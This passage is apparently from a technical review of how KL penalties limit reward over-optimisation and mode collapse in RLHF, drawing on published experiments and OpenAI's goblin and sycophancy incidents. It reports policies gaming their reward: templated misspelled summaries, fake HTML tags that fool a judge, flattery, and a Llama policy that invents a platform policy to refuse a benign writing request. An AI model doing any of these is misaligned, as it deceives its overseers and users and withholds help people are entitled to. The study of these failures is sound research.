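Two runs differed only in the weight of the KL term. The run with a weight of 0 reached the highest rewards, but its completions became very similar in wording. Raising the weight to 0.35 made the reward level off slightly lower and kept the wording almost as varied as in the original LLaMA model's completions.

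The team saw several stock patterns across their collapsed models:

- refusals accompanied by apologies
- false claims to work on a large technology company's support team
- irrelevant platitudes at the end of each answer

They do not tie these examples to the run with a weight of zero, so some may come from models trained with a penalty.

They then varied the weight from 0 to 0.5, with five random seeds, starting from either plain LLaMA or a version fine-tuned on 12,379 instruction-answer examples. Starting from the fine-tuned version gave a wider range of weights at which rewards were high and similarity was low. A likely reason is that the fine-tuned version already answers questions, so it can gain reward without moving as far from its starting point as plain LLaMA, which is trained to continue text.

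The better starting point also helped in a separate set of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The SuperHF policy that started from the instruction-tuned model ranked first of eight models, while the one that started from plain LLaMA did much worse. Mukobi and colleagues suggest that the weaker policy had over-optimised its reward.

Their comparison between weights of 0 and 0.35 applies to their own method and does not carry over directly to PPO. They also tried PPO, but 37 per cent of those runs became unstable during the search for good settings, and PPO did not significantly raise rewards when it started from plain LLaMA.

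*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) found a sharp change at much smaller KL weights. With a reward for factual accuracy and a weight of 0.001, the policy learned to give brief, uninformative answers, which contain few errors because they make few claims. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. The result shows that a very weak penalty can fail in much the same way as no penalty.

### Tests on newer open models

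Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared training with and without a KL penalty on three sizes of Qwen 2.5. They used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, and fitted their reward models to preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano. The same model then judged how often each policy's answer beat a reference answer:

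| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |

Without the penalty, training barely helped the two smaller models. The 3-billion-parameter model improved a good deal, but less than it did with the penalty. The team stopped runs early based on win rate, so these figures are closer to each policy's best result than to what it would have reached with further training. The penalty therefore appears to help well before complete collapse. However, a lower win rate doesn't show that responses became formulaic, because a policy can lose to the reference answer for other reasons.

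The method that Ackermann and colleagues propose steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward. In this test, it had a higher win rate than the KL penalty at all three sizes, without using a KL penalty itself.

In another experiment, policies were trained on school-level maths problems, and a small language model with access to the correct answers scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a KL penalty, the scores of the 0.5-billion-parameter policy rose sharply, while its true accuracy peaked early. The policy had learned to fill its answers with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to give wrong answers high scores. Accuracy fell most in the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, from 37.5 per cent before training to 1.9 per cent after it. With a KL penalty, that policy's accuracy rose to 55.5 per cent.

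In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 4B without a KL penalty for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was a score from 0 to 9 given by fixed judges, which were language models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that the team had trained to reproduce scores from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

Most policies trained with judges that gave a score immediately eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from those judges, but gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same policies rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

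Policies trained with other judges, which wrote out their reasoning before scoring, also did well with gpt-oss-120b. One Llama policy did so by refusing to help. When the prompt was to write at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the model's response cited a platform policy against the request, included an invented text of that policy, and ended with a note praising the refusal. The team read 100 of the model's outputs and found the same strategy throughout. On a separate creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the model still scored 89.6 per cent against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

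Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues think the policies had found effective strategies by then. The growth equation gives a similar curve for a template that starts out rare.

The refusals complicate the explanation for the weddings, because a judge that scores how well a response follows the request should favour different answers to different requests. The Llama policy mentioned the topic of each request, but only to fill a gap in a fixed template. A reward that depends on the prompt can therefore still produce one template across prompts, if the template exploits an error that the judge makes on almost all of them.

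It is less clear that a penalty would have prevented the refusals. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out because they had not seen it improve performance. In additional runs with a penalty, policies still exploited the judges that scored immediately.

Neither 2026 paper tracked how the variety of responses to a single prompt changed during these runs. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without a KL penalty, but it studied planning tasks with no learned reward model.

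### Small models, few seeds and narrow rewards

The largest policy in these tests had 8 billion parameters, and the best-known samples come from a version of GPT-2. A more capable model could find a high-scoring template sooner, or find one that is harder for a reader to notice, but the existing results don't show which is more likely. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained more from training without the penalty than the smaller ones did, but its training was stopped early, so its behaviour in a longer run is unknown.

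Several of the most striking examples also come from a single run. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so two runs can drift by different amounts for reasons other than the penalty. The wedding policy arose by accident in one run, whereas Mukobi and colleagues used five seeds for their range of weights, and Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process three times at 1.5 billion parameters.

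The main limitation of the early cases is their choice of reward. A sentiment classifier doesn't reward relevance or good grammar, so it is unusually easy for a model to score well with a single string. Reward models for chat cover more qualities, but Liu and colleagues show that they can still have one weakness that a model can exploit on almost every prompt. How often this happens with the much larger reward models used for commercial systems is unknown.

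Training length also complicates the comparison, because a KL penalty makes the policy change more slowly. After the same number of steps, an unpenalised policy has usually moved further and earned more reward, so some of its extra sameness may come from effectively having trained for longer. A fairer comparison would stop both runs at the same reward and then measure variety within and across prompts. Mukobi and colleagues came closest to this by plotting reward and similarity together throughout training. But their similarity score compares answers to different prompts, so it could miss a policy that gives one fixed answer to each question.

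## How a stock pattern scores well without helping

A reward model can rank ordinary responses well and still give its highest scores to unhelpful text. The comparisons it was trained on cover only a small part of the text a policy could write, and the policy moves away from that part during training.

### From comparisons to a misplaced score

A reward model's training loss depends only on the gap in score between the preferred response and the rejected one. The model can therefore reduce its loss by rewarding any feature that is more common in preferred responses, even if that feature wasn't why the labeler chose them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training dataset for reward models. When only one of the two responses used a list, people chose the one with the list 65.5 per cent of the time. For technical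 jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent.

Suppose a reward model had no information about a response except whether it contained a list. Its loss would be lowest if it predicted that lists win 65.5 per cent of the time, which requires a score gap of

$$r_{\text{list}}-r_{\text{no list}}=\ln\frac{0.655}{0.345}=0.64$$

This describes past choices reasonably well, but a policy trained on it earns an extra 0.64 whenever it uses a list, whatever the prompt. Under the exponential updates described earlier, a total step size of 10 would multiply the odds of using a list by about 600. The policy would end up using lists almost every time, even though people favoured them in about two cases out of three.

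A real reward model processes the whole response, so it can learn that lists suit some questions better than others. But it can learn this only from its training comparisons, and its scores for text very different from those comparisons are extrapolations.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how unreliable these extrapolations are. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter versions were about equally accurate, agreeing with people 71.4 per cent of the time with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when used to pick the best of 16 samples, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different samples more than half the time. Training a policy against one of them made the reward models disagree more, especially when the KL penalty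 was weak. The human comparisons used to train the reward models had largely determined their scores for ordinary text, but their scores for unusual text depended partly on the random seed.

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of a course on training with human feedback. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns high rewards on new prompts too, so testing it on unseen prompts with the same reward model won't reveal the problem.

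### The over-optimised summariser

Stiennon and colleagues trained several 1.3-billion-parameter policies against an early reward model of the same size, each with a different KL penalty weight. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit users had written.

| Weight of the penalty, β | KL divergence from the supervised model |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 nats |
| 0.07 | 9.4 nats |
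| 0.05 | 19.0 nats |
| Not given | about 250 nats |

Labelers liked the summaries more as the policies began to move away from the supervised model. With further optimisation, they liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted that their preference would stay high. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

At 250 nats, the policy was far outside the reward model's training data. Over a summary of about 50 tokens, that is 5 nats per token, so the policy typically gave each token about 150 times the probability that the supervised model did. Of the roughly 47,000 comparisons used to train the reward model, about 2,600 included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and that policy had a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats. The most heavily selected summaries in the data were the best of 63 samples, equivalent to 3.2 nats.

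The team published eight summaries from the policy at 250 nats. Three of them, split into their parts, show the template:

| Part | Gymnastics post | Work computer post | Broken fridge post |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the human summary says | A 28-year-old man in San Jose wants to learn gymnastics | The author left a password saved at work, and the replacement watches Netflix all day | The fridge broke a month ago, and the landlord has not repaired it despite many discussions |
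| Someone causes a delay | "28yo dude stubbornly postponees" | "employee stubbornly postponees" | "landlord stubbornly postponees" |
| It seems unreasonable | "despite obvious interest???" | "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" | "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" |
| It does harm | "negatively effecting long term fitness progress" | "negatively effecting productivity" | "negatively effecting lease" |
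| The harm has two sides | "both personally and academically" | "both personally and company effort" | "both financially and relationally" |
| The author wants help | "policy pls" | "at work now pls halp" | "now please pls halp" |

All eight summaries contain "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row, a misspelled "thoughtwise" and the word "pls".

The gymnastics summary leaves out San Jose, which anyone recommending a class would need to know. The work computer summary mentions neither the password nor Netflix, and a reader would think someone was putting off a replacement. The fridge summary is closest to its post, but it leaves out the month-long wait and adds a compromise offer that the human summary doesn't mention. Stiennon and colleagues considered the samples poor but thought they gave the rough gist.

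The template probably came from the kind of post in the data. About two-thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and the instructions asked labelers to consider whether a summary served the same purpose as the post, which was often to ask for advice. Summaries that described a conflict, its effects and a request for help would often have won. A template with all three can score well on any post, even one about learning gymnastics. The misspellings probably survived because the comparisons contained little or nothing like them for labelers to reject.

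Tests on ordinary summaries showed little sign of this. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model from the same project scored the original summary higher than a version with the participants' roles swapped 92.9 per cent of the time. It scored summaries that people had improved with small edits higher than the unedited versions 79.4 per cent of the time, while a separate group of human judges preferred the edited versions 84.1 per cent of the time.

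Replacing the learned reward with a formula would not have solved the problem. When the team instead selected summaries by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

### When labelers reward the pattern

Some stock patterns score well because labelers actually prefer them. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96 per cent of cases for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news. Both summarisers were trained with a KL penalty (β = 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news).

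Copying has an advantage because labelers had instructions to reject summaries with information that was not in the source, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copying model's summaries were accurate for Reddit posts and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model, which paraphrased more.

The researchers suspected that labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people because some labelers checked mainly for copying, which is quick to do, and the team failed to notice in time. Labelers slightly preferred an even simpler method to the trained policy. Copying the first three sentences of the source won 55 per cent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60 per cent on news.

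This failure and the "pls halp" summaries need different remedies. A reward model that predicted these labelers more accurately would reward copying at least as strongly. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues changed the labeling process. They trained labelers before using their work, gave them regular feedback and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

### Length, lists and bold text

Showing people and reward models the same edited responses can separate a reward model's own errors from the tastes of labelers. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite each response to add one of these features, then rewrite the result to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

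The team tested four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, which disagreed on average with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. For lists the figure was only about 15 per cent, so people largely shared the models' preference for lists. For jargon and vagueness it was above 50 per cent, which is worse than chance. The team suggests that vague claims may have done well in the training data because they are hard to prove wrong. A policy could exploit this by giving broad, safe answers to every question.

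Length bias is an older example. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the edited version higher 62.6 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time. Their policies learned to write longer summaries. When the team adjusted for length, preference for the policies' summaries over the human ones fell by about 5 percentage points, but labelers still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65 per cent of the time.

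Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested formatting by taking responses with a feature, such as bold text, and removing only that feature. An unbiased scorer would choose the formatted version 50 per cent of the time:

| Scorer | Bold text | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| FsfairX, 8 billion parameters | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
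| OffsetBias, 8 billion parameters | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several other biases. It favoured bold text less than FsfairX did but favoured lists more, so correcting some biases can strengthen another.

The team then measured how little data it takes to create a bias. They began with a set of comparisons from which they had removed every response with bold text or lists. A reward model trained on this set chose bold text 57.5 per cent of the time and lists 51 per cent. When they added pairs in which the formatted version always won, equal to 0.7 per cent of the data, these figures rose to 88 and 77.5 per cent. Adding only 0.14 per cent, at most about 100 pairs, still raised the figure for lists to 71.5 per cent.

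The experiment probably overstates how easily this happens by accident. Unlike ordinary preference data, the filtered data contained no examples in which a list lost, so nothing contradicted the added pairs. Even so, a small group of labelers with a consistent taste could have a large effect on any feature that is rare in the rest of the data.

Policies trained on the biased reward models learned the same biases. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a reward model biased towards bold text and lists. PPO, even with a starting KL weight of 0.01, made both features more common than a single round of direct preference optimisation did. Repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation, with new responses from the current policy each time, also strengthened the bias. Changing the format of an answer is easier than improving its content, so a policy that keeps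 trying new responses soon finds the formats that earn extra reward.

### Repetition across conversations

A reward model scores each response separately, so it cannot penalise repetition across responses, even if it correctly predicts every individual choice labelers make. Labelers don't judge a thousand answers together either. If an assistant opens every answer with the same compliment, the compliment gets the same credit the thousandth time as the first.

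Tests with users can have the same gap. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts that training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had overpowered the main rewards. Users in trials preferred the new version. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI did not test for flattery before release.

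OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. One goblin in an answer could be charming, and the pattern became obvious only over many conversations.

After GPT-5.4 made the habit worse, OpenAI found that it was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

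The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for outputs on the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

The audit compared outputs for the same task, which rules out differences between tasks. But the outputs that mentioned creatures may also have been more playful in other ways, so the audit links the reward to the habit without showing that the word itself raised the score. A closer test would replace "goblin" with a plain word and score the response again, much as Zhang and colleagues did with bold text.

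The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions rose by almost the same proportion without them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread such a habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the model's outputs.
4. Developers use some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
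5. The next model produces the word more readily.

A search of the supervised data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction in Codex to suppress mentions of these creatures.

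OpenAI does not say what KL penalty it used, so the goblins illustrate a rewarded tic but do not test the penalty. They are also far from complete mode collapse. The published increases are relative, so the share of answers that mentioned a goblin can't be calculated from them. The fourth step could still weaken a penalty in later training. If the supervised model already uses the word often, a policy that keeps using it has not drifted from its reference model.

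### Retraining on new responses

The most direct way to correct extrapolation errors is to show labelers what the policy now writes. If they reject a few hundred summaries containing "negatively effecting", the next reward model can learn to give the phrase a lower score. Stiennon and colleagues added about 17,600 comparisons for their final reward models, and about 12,000 of these included a summary from a policy trained against the earlier reward model. The final policies had KL divergences of 14 to 18 nats, so their good results do not show how the new reward models would score text at 250 nats.

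Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model retrained regularly with one trained once, using 60,000 labels for each. Labelers preferred the policy with the retrained reward model in 64 per cent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65 per cent on news. In the simpler style tasks, retraining made no clear difference. Retraining also made quality control harder, because a careless worker's labels could enter training before anyone noticed. The copying summarisers came from these retrained runs, so retraining did not correct a pattern that labelers favoured.

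*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of retraining in a simulated setting. Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round, but the gains became smaller. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. A new reward model may penalise an old template, but a policy that has nearly stopped writing anything else produces few alternatives for training to reinforce.

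### Combining several reward models

Another approach is to score each response with several reward models and distrust high scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance:

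$$R=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of reward models, $r_i$ is the score from model $i$ and $\bar r$ is the average score. Suppose four reward models give a template a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −1, while all five give an ordinary answer a score of 1. The template's average is 2.2, so it still ranks above the ordinary answer when scores are averaged. Its lowest score is −1, and the formula with $\lambda=0.5$ gives it 0.92, so it ranks below the ordinary answer under the other two rules.

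Coste and colleagues tested this with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Without a KL penalty, both cautious rules reduced over-optimisation under PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing it required a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's performance.

In this experiment, a larger reward model took the place of people, both labelling the training comparisons and scoring the final policies. If it scored some pattern too highly, the experiment would have counted that pattern as an improvement. The results therefore show that an ensemble can correct errors in fitting the labels, but not whether it corrects errors in the labels themselves.

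Eisenstein and colleagues found such a limit with human preference data. Ensembles worked better than single reward models, especially when their members had different pretraining seeds. But when all the members gave high scores to the same bad pattern, the policy still exploited it. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisers trained for quality became too wordy. If all five reward models in the example above gave the template a 3, it would be selected under every rule.

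*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out and the resulting policy approaches the best one for the average reward. If that average is biased, the policy approaches the best one for the biased reward.

### Correcting known biases

If developers know which pattern the reward model overvalues, they can add comparisons in which that pattern loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for their five features. The share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with people fell modestly, from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and performance on a general benchmark for reward models changed little.

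Zhang and colleagues split the reward model's output into two scores. Training pushes one score to track formatting, such as the number of bold words, and pushes the other not to. Developers then discard the formatting score. In the version that did best on bold text and lists together, the preference for bold text fell from 89 to 50.5 per cent and for lists from 92.5 to 53 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 98.3 to 97.2 per cent, while accuracy on reasoning comparisons rose from 85.1 to 89.7 per cent.

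Deleting every comparison with bold text or lists also removed the bias, but it discarded 57 per cent of the data, and accuracy on the harder chat comparisons fell from 71.4 to 64.4 per cent.

These corrections work only for patterns that someone has identified and can count. Lists are easy to count, but few developers would have thought to count mentions of goblins. A correction for lists can also go too far, because a list is often the best format for a recipe or other instructions.

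### Scoring responses as a group

Under all of these remedies, the reward for a response still doesn't depend on what else the policy writes, so some recent methods score several responses to the same prompt together. *Creative Priming* (2026) multiplies each response's quality score by its distance in meaning from the others in its group. A high-quality response that closely resembles the others therefore gets a low reward, as does an unusual response of poor quality.

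A variety reward based on the average distance to the other responses can still reward copies. If five of six responses are identical and the sixth is completely different, at a distance of 1, each copy has an average distance of 0.2. *Forty Shades of Blue* instead uses the distance to the nearest other response, which is zero for all five copies. It gives this reward only to responses above a quality threshold, and it subtracts points for superficial differences.

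Scoring by group makes training less exact because each response's reward depends on the others. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the usual policy gradient does not account for how making one response more likely changes the diversity scores of the rest. An alternative is to give the whole group a single score, such as the number of distinct clusters it contains.

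These methods compare answers to the same prompt, so they are better at detecting a policy that repeats one answer than one that uses the same layout for every question. Comparing embedding distances across prompts would not help much, because they barely reflect a shared layout when the topics differ.

*RebuttalAgent* (2026) trains a model to reply to reviewers of academic papers. Without a reward for variety, the model wrote repetitive, templated replies that still scored well on format and content. The developers added a bonus for replies that differed in meaning from a list of generic ones, and the replies became more varied. The bonus can discourage a template across many prompts, but only if the template resembles something on the list, so a new stock reply would earn the full bonus until someone noticed it.

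## How the KL penalty holds the model back

The KL penalty leaves the reward model's score unchanged and subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the reference model. Other fixes, such as retraining the reward model, using an ensemble or adding a variety bonus, change the score itself. With the KL penalty, the best possible policy still includes every response the reference model could have written and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, instead of repeating a single response.

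### The target distribution

For one prompt, which the formulas below leave out to keep them short, the penalised objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Now take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each one by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

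Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of this new distribution:

$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$$

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence from $\pi^*$. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the target distribution of the training run.

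The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which three ordinary answers have rewards of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8 and a template has a reward of 1.5.

| β | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Template | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 29% | 16% | 16% | 1.05 | 0.02 nats |
| 0.5 | 36% | 27% | 12% | 25% | 1.10 | 0.10 nats |
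| 0.2 | 20% | 15% | 4% | 61% | 1.30 | 0.80 nats |
| 0.1 | 3% | 2% | 0.2% | 95% | 1.48 | 2.02 nats |

At β = 0.2, a policy that always wrote the template would get a reward of 1.5 minus a KL penalty of 0.46, for a total of 1.04. A policy that stayed identical to the reference model would score 1.01. The target scores 1.14, more than either.

In the target, the odds between responses $i$ and $j$ are their odds in the reference model multiplied by $e^{(r_i-r_j)/\beta}$. A reward gap equal to β multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a gap of five times β multiplies them by 148. A β of 0.05 means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling both β and every reward gives the same target. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have a variance of 1 on the reference model's samples. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the target unchanged, so the reward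 model's arbitrary zero point does no harm here, unlike in inverse probability scaling.

In practice, training only approximates the target. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the target's average reward in their sentiment task by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training samples, their policy's average reward was still clearly below that of the target at the same KL divergence, although longer training closed most of the gap. They could make this comparison only at low KL divergences, because when the target is far from the reference model, the reference model almost never produces the responses that hold most of the target's probability.

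### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues point out that the target has the form of a posterior in Bayes' rule, the updated belief that comes from combining a prior belief with evidence. Here the reference model is the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence.

Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. The reference model writes text A 70 per cent of the time and text B 30 per cent, and their probabilities of being inoffensive are 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying the two probabilities for each text gives 0.35 for A and 0.27 for B. Scaled to sum to 1, these give a target distribution of 56 per cent A and 44 per cent B, which is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

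With β at 0.5, the evidence counts twice, so the factors become 0.25 and 0.81 and B's share rises to 58 per cent. With β at 0.05, the same judgment counts twenty times, as if twenty independent judges had all agreed. That is hard to defend as a way of updating a belief, so the Bayesian reading is most natural when the reward is on the scale of a log probability and β is close to 1.

This reading is mainly useful for separating two faults that look alike in the model's outputs. The target may be wrong because the reward or β is wrong, or training may approximate a good target badly. More training can help only with the second fault. Under this reading, one can also reach the same target without training a policy. If all rewards are zero or negative, a program can sample from the reference model and keep each response with probability $e^{r/\beta}$. Korbak and colleagues give this filtering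 as the simplest example, though it is slow when few responses pass.

They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Maximising reward without a KL term makes a model degenerate, while some methods that minimise divergence from a target work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that the divergence explains why training with a KL penalty succeeds. This explains persuasively why variety survives, but it helps little in choosing β. They also acknowledge that it does not explain why average reward tends to grow in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

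### Stopping early instead

Unpenalised exponential updates pass through the same distributions. After a total step size of $s$, each probability is proportional to its starting value times $e^{s r_i}$, which is the target for β = 1/$s$. A total step size of 5 gives the row for β = 0.2, and 10 gives the row for β = 0.1. Without the penalty, further updates move the model past these distributions towards collapse. In this idealised case, stopping an unpenalised run at $s$ = 1/β gives the same distribution that a penalised run settles at.

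In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a "proxy" reward model of the same size. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "gold" score in place of people. Across several strengths of KL penalty, the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores.

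Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and later evidence conflicts with it. In the Qwen 2.5 comparison described earlier, Ackermann and colleagues stopped runs early based on win rate, and the penalised policies still scored higher at all three model sizes. If the penalty only had the same effect as early stopping, the best scores should have been about equal.

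A KL penalty and early stopping can give different results because real updates do not follow the exponential path. The target has the highest average reward of any distribution at its KL divergence, so a policy that leaves the path earns less reward at the same divergence. Sampling noise and shared parameters can change a policy in ways that increase its KL divergence without raising the reward. A penalty discourages these changes throughout the run, while early stopping only limits how much they can accumulate.

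### Variety and fluency

The penalty combines an entropy bonus with a reward for text that the reference model finds likely, the split that Jaques and colleagues made for dialogue models:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\beta\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

With the entropy term alone, the target is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, as though the reference model assigned every possible string the same probability. The GPT-2 vocabulary that Ziegler and colleagues used has 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{113}$ possible strings of 24 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. A policy can therefore get a large entropy bonus without writing a sentence, as happened in the entropy-bonus run described earlier.

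The likelihood term removes this option. If the reference model gives the tokens of a fluent continuation an average log probability of −3 and the tokens of a gibberish string an average of −10, the difference over 24 tokens is 168 nats. With β at 0.05, the gibberish would need a reward 8.4 points higher to match the fluent continuation. The term also favours text that fits the prompt, because the reference model's probabilities depend on the prompt. A cheerful sentence about a wedding may be likely after a scene in a church and very unlikely after a report of a plane crash.

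However, the likelihood term can't preserve variety without the entropy term. It adds $\beta\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the reward of each response, an amount that doesn't change during training, so the best policy again puts all its probability on one response. In the four-response example, that response is the template when β is 0.2. When β is 1, it is answer 1, which scores lower than the template but was the most common to begin with.

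### Fluent output with the wrong aim

Neither term indicates whether the reward is right. For example, the sign-flip accident described earlier trained the policy towards what labelers disliked while still holding it close to natural language. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

The formula for the target gives the same outcome. Reversing the sign of only the reward replaces $e^{r/\beta}$ with $e^{-r/\beta}$. In the four-response example with β at 0.2, answer 3, which has the lowest reward, rises from 20 to 43 per cent and becomes the most common response, while the template's share falls to 0.7 per cent. Every response is still one that the reference model could produce.

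The same reasoning applies to less extreme faults than a reversed sign, such as a reward model that overvalues flattery. The penalty limits how much flattery the policy adds and keeps the output grammatical, but it doesn't make the output more useful. In some settings this makes a fault harder to notice, since people would spot gibberish at once.

### One penalty per token

In training, the penalty is a sum over tokens. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, set out the usual arrangement, in which each token has its own KL term and the reward model's score arrives only at the end of the response:

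$$\text{reward at token }t=-\beta\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}+\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{at the last token}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the token at position $t$, given the prompt and the text so far. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, these terms add up to the penalty on the whole response.

The KL penalty is concentrated on tokens where the policy and the reference model assign different probabilities. Suppose a policy has learned to begin its answers with "Great", and gives the word a probability of 0.8 where the reference model gives it 0.1. With β at 0.05, the penalty for that token is $0.05\times\ln 8$, or about 0.10. If the policy matches the reference model from then on, the rest of the answer adds no penalty, so training keeps the habit if it raises the final score by more than about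 0.10.

### Fixed or adjustable weight

The simplest choice is to keep β constant. Ziegler and colleagues did this for summarisation, but in their style tasks they adjusted β to reach a chosen KL divergence, because runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances. Their controller first measures the relative error and limits it to 20 per cent either way:

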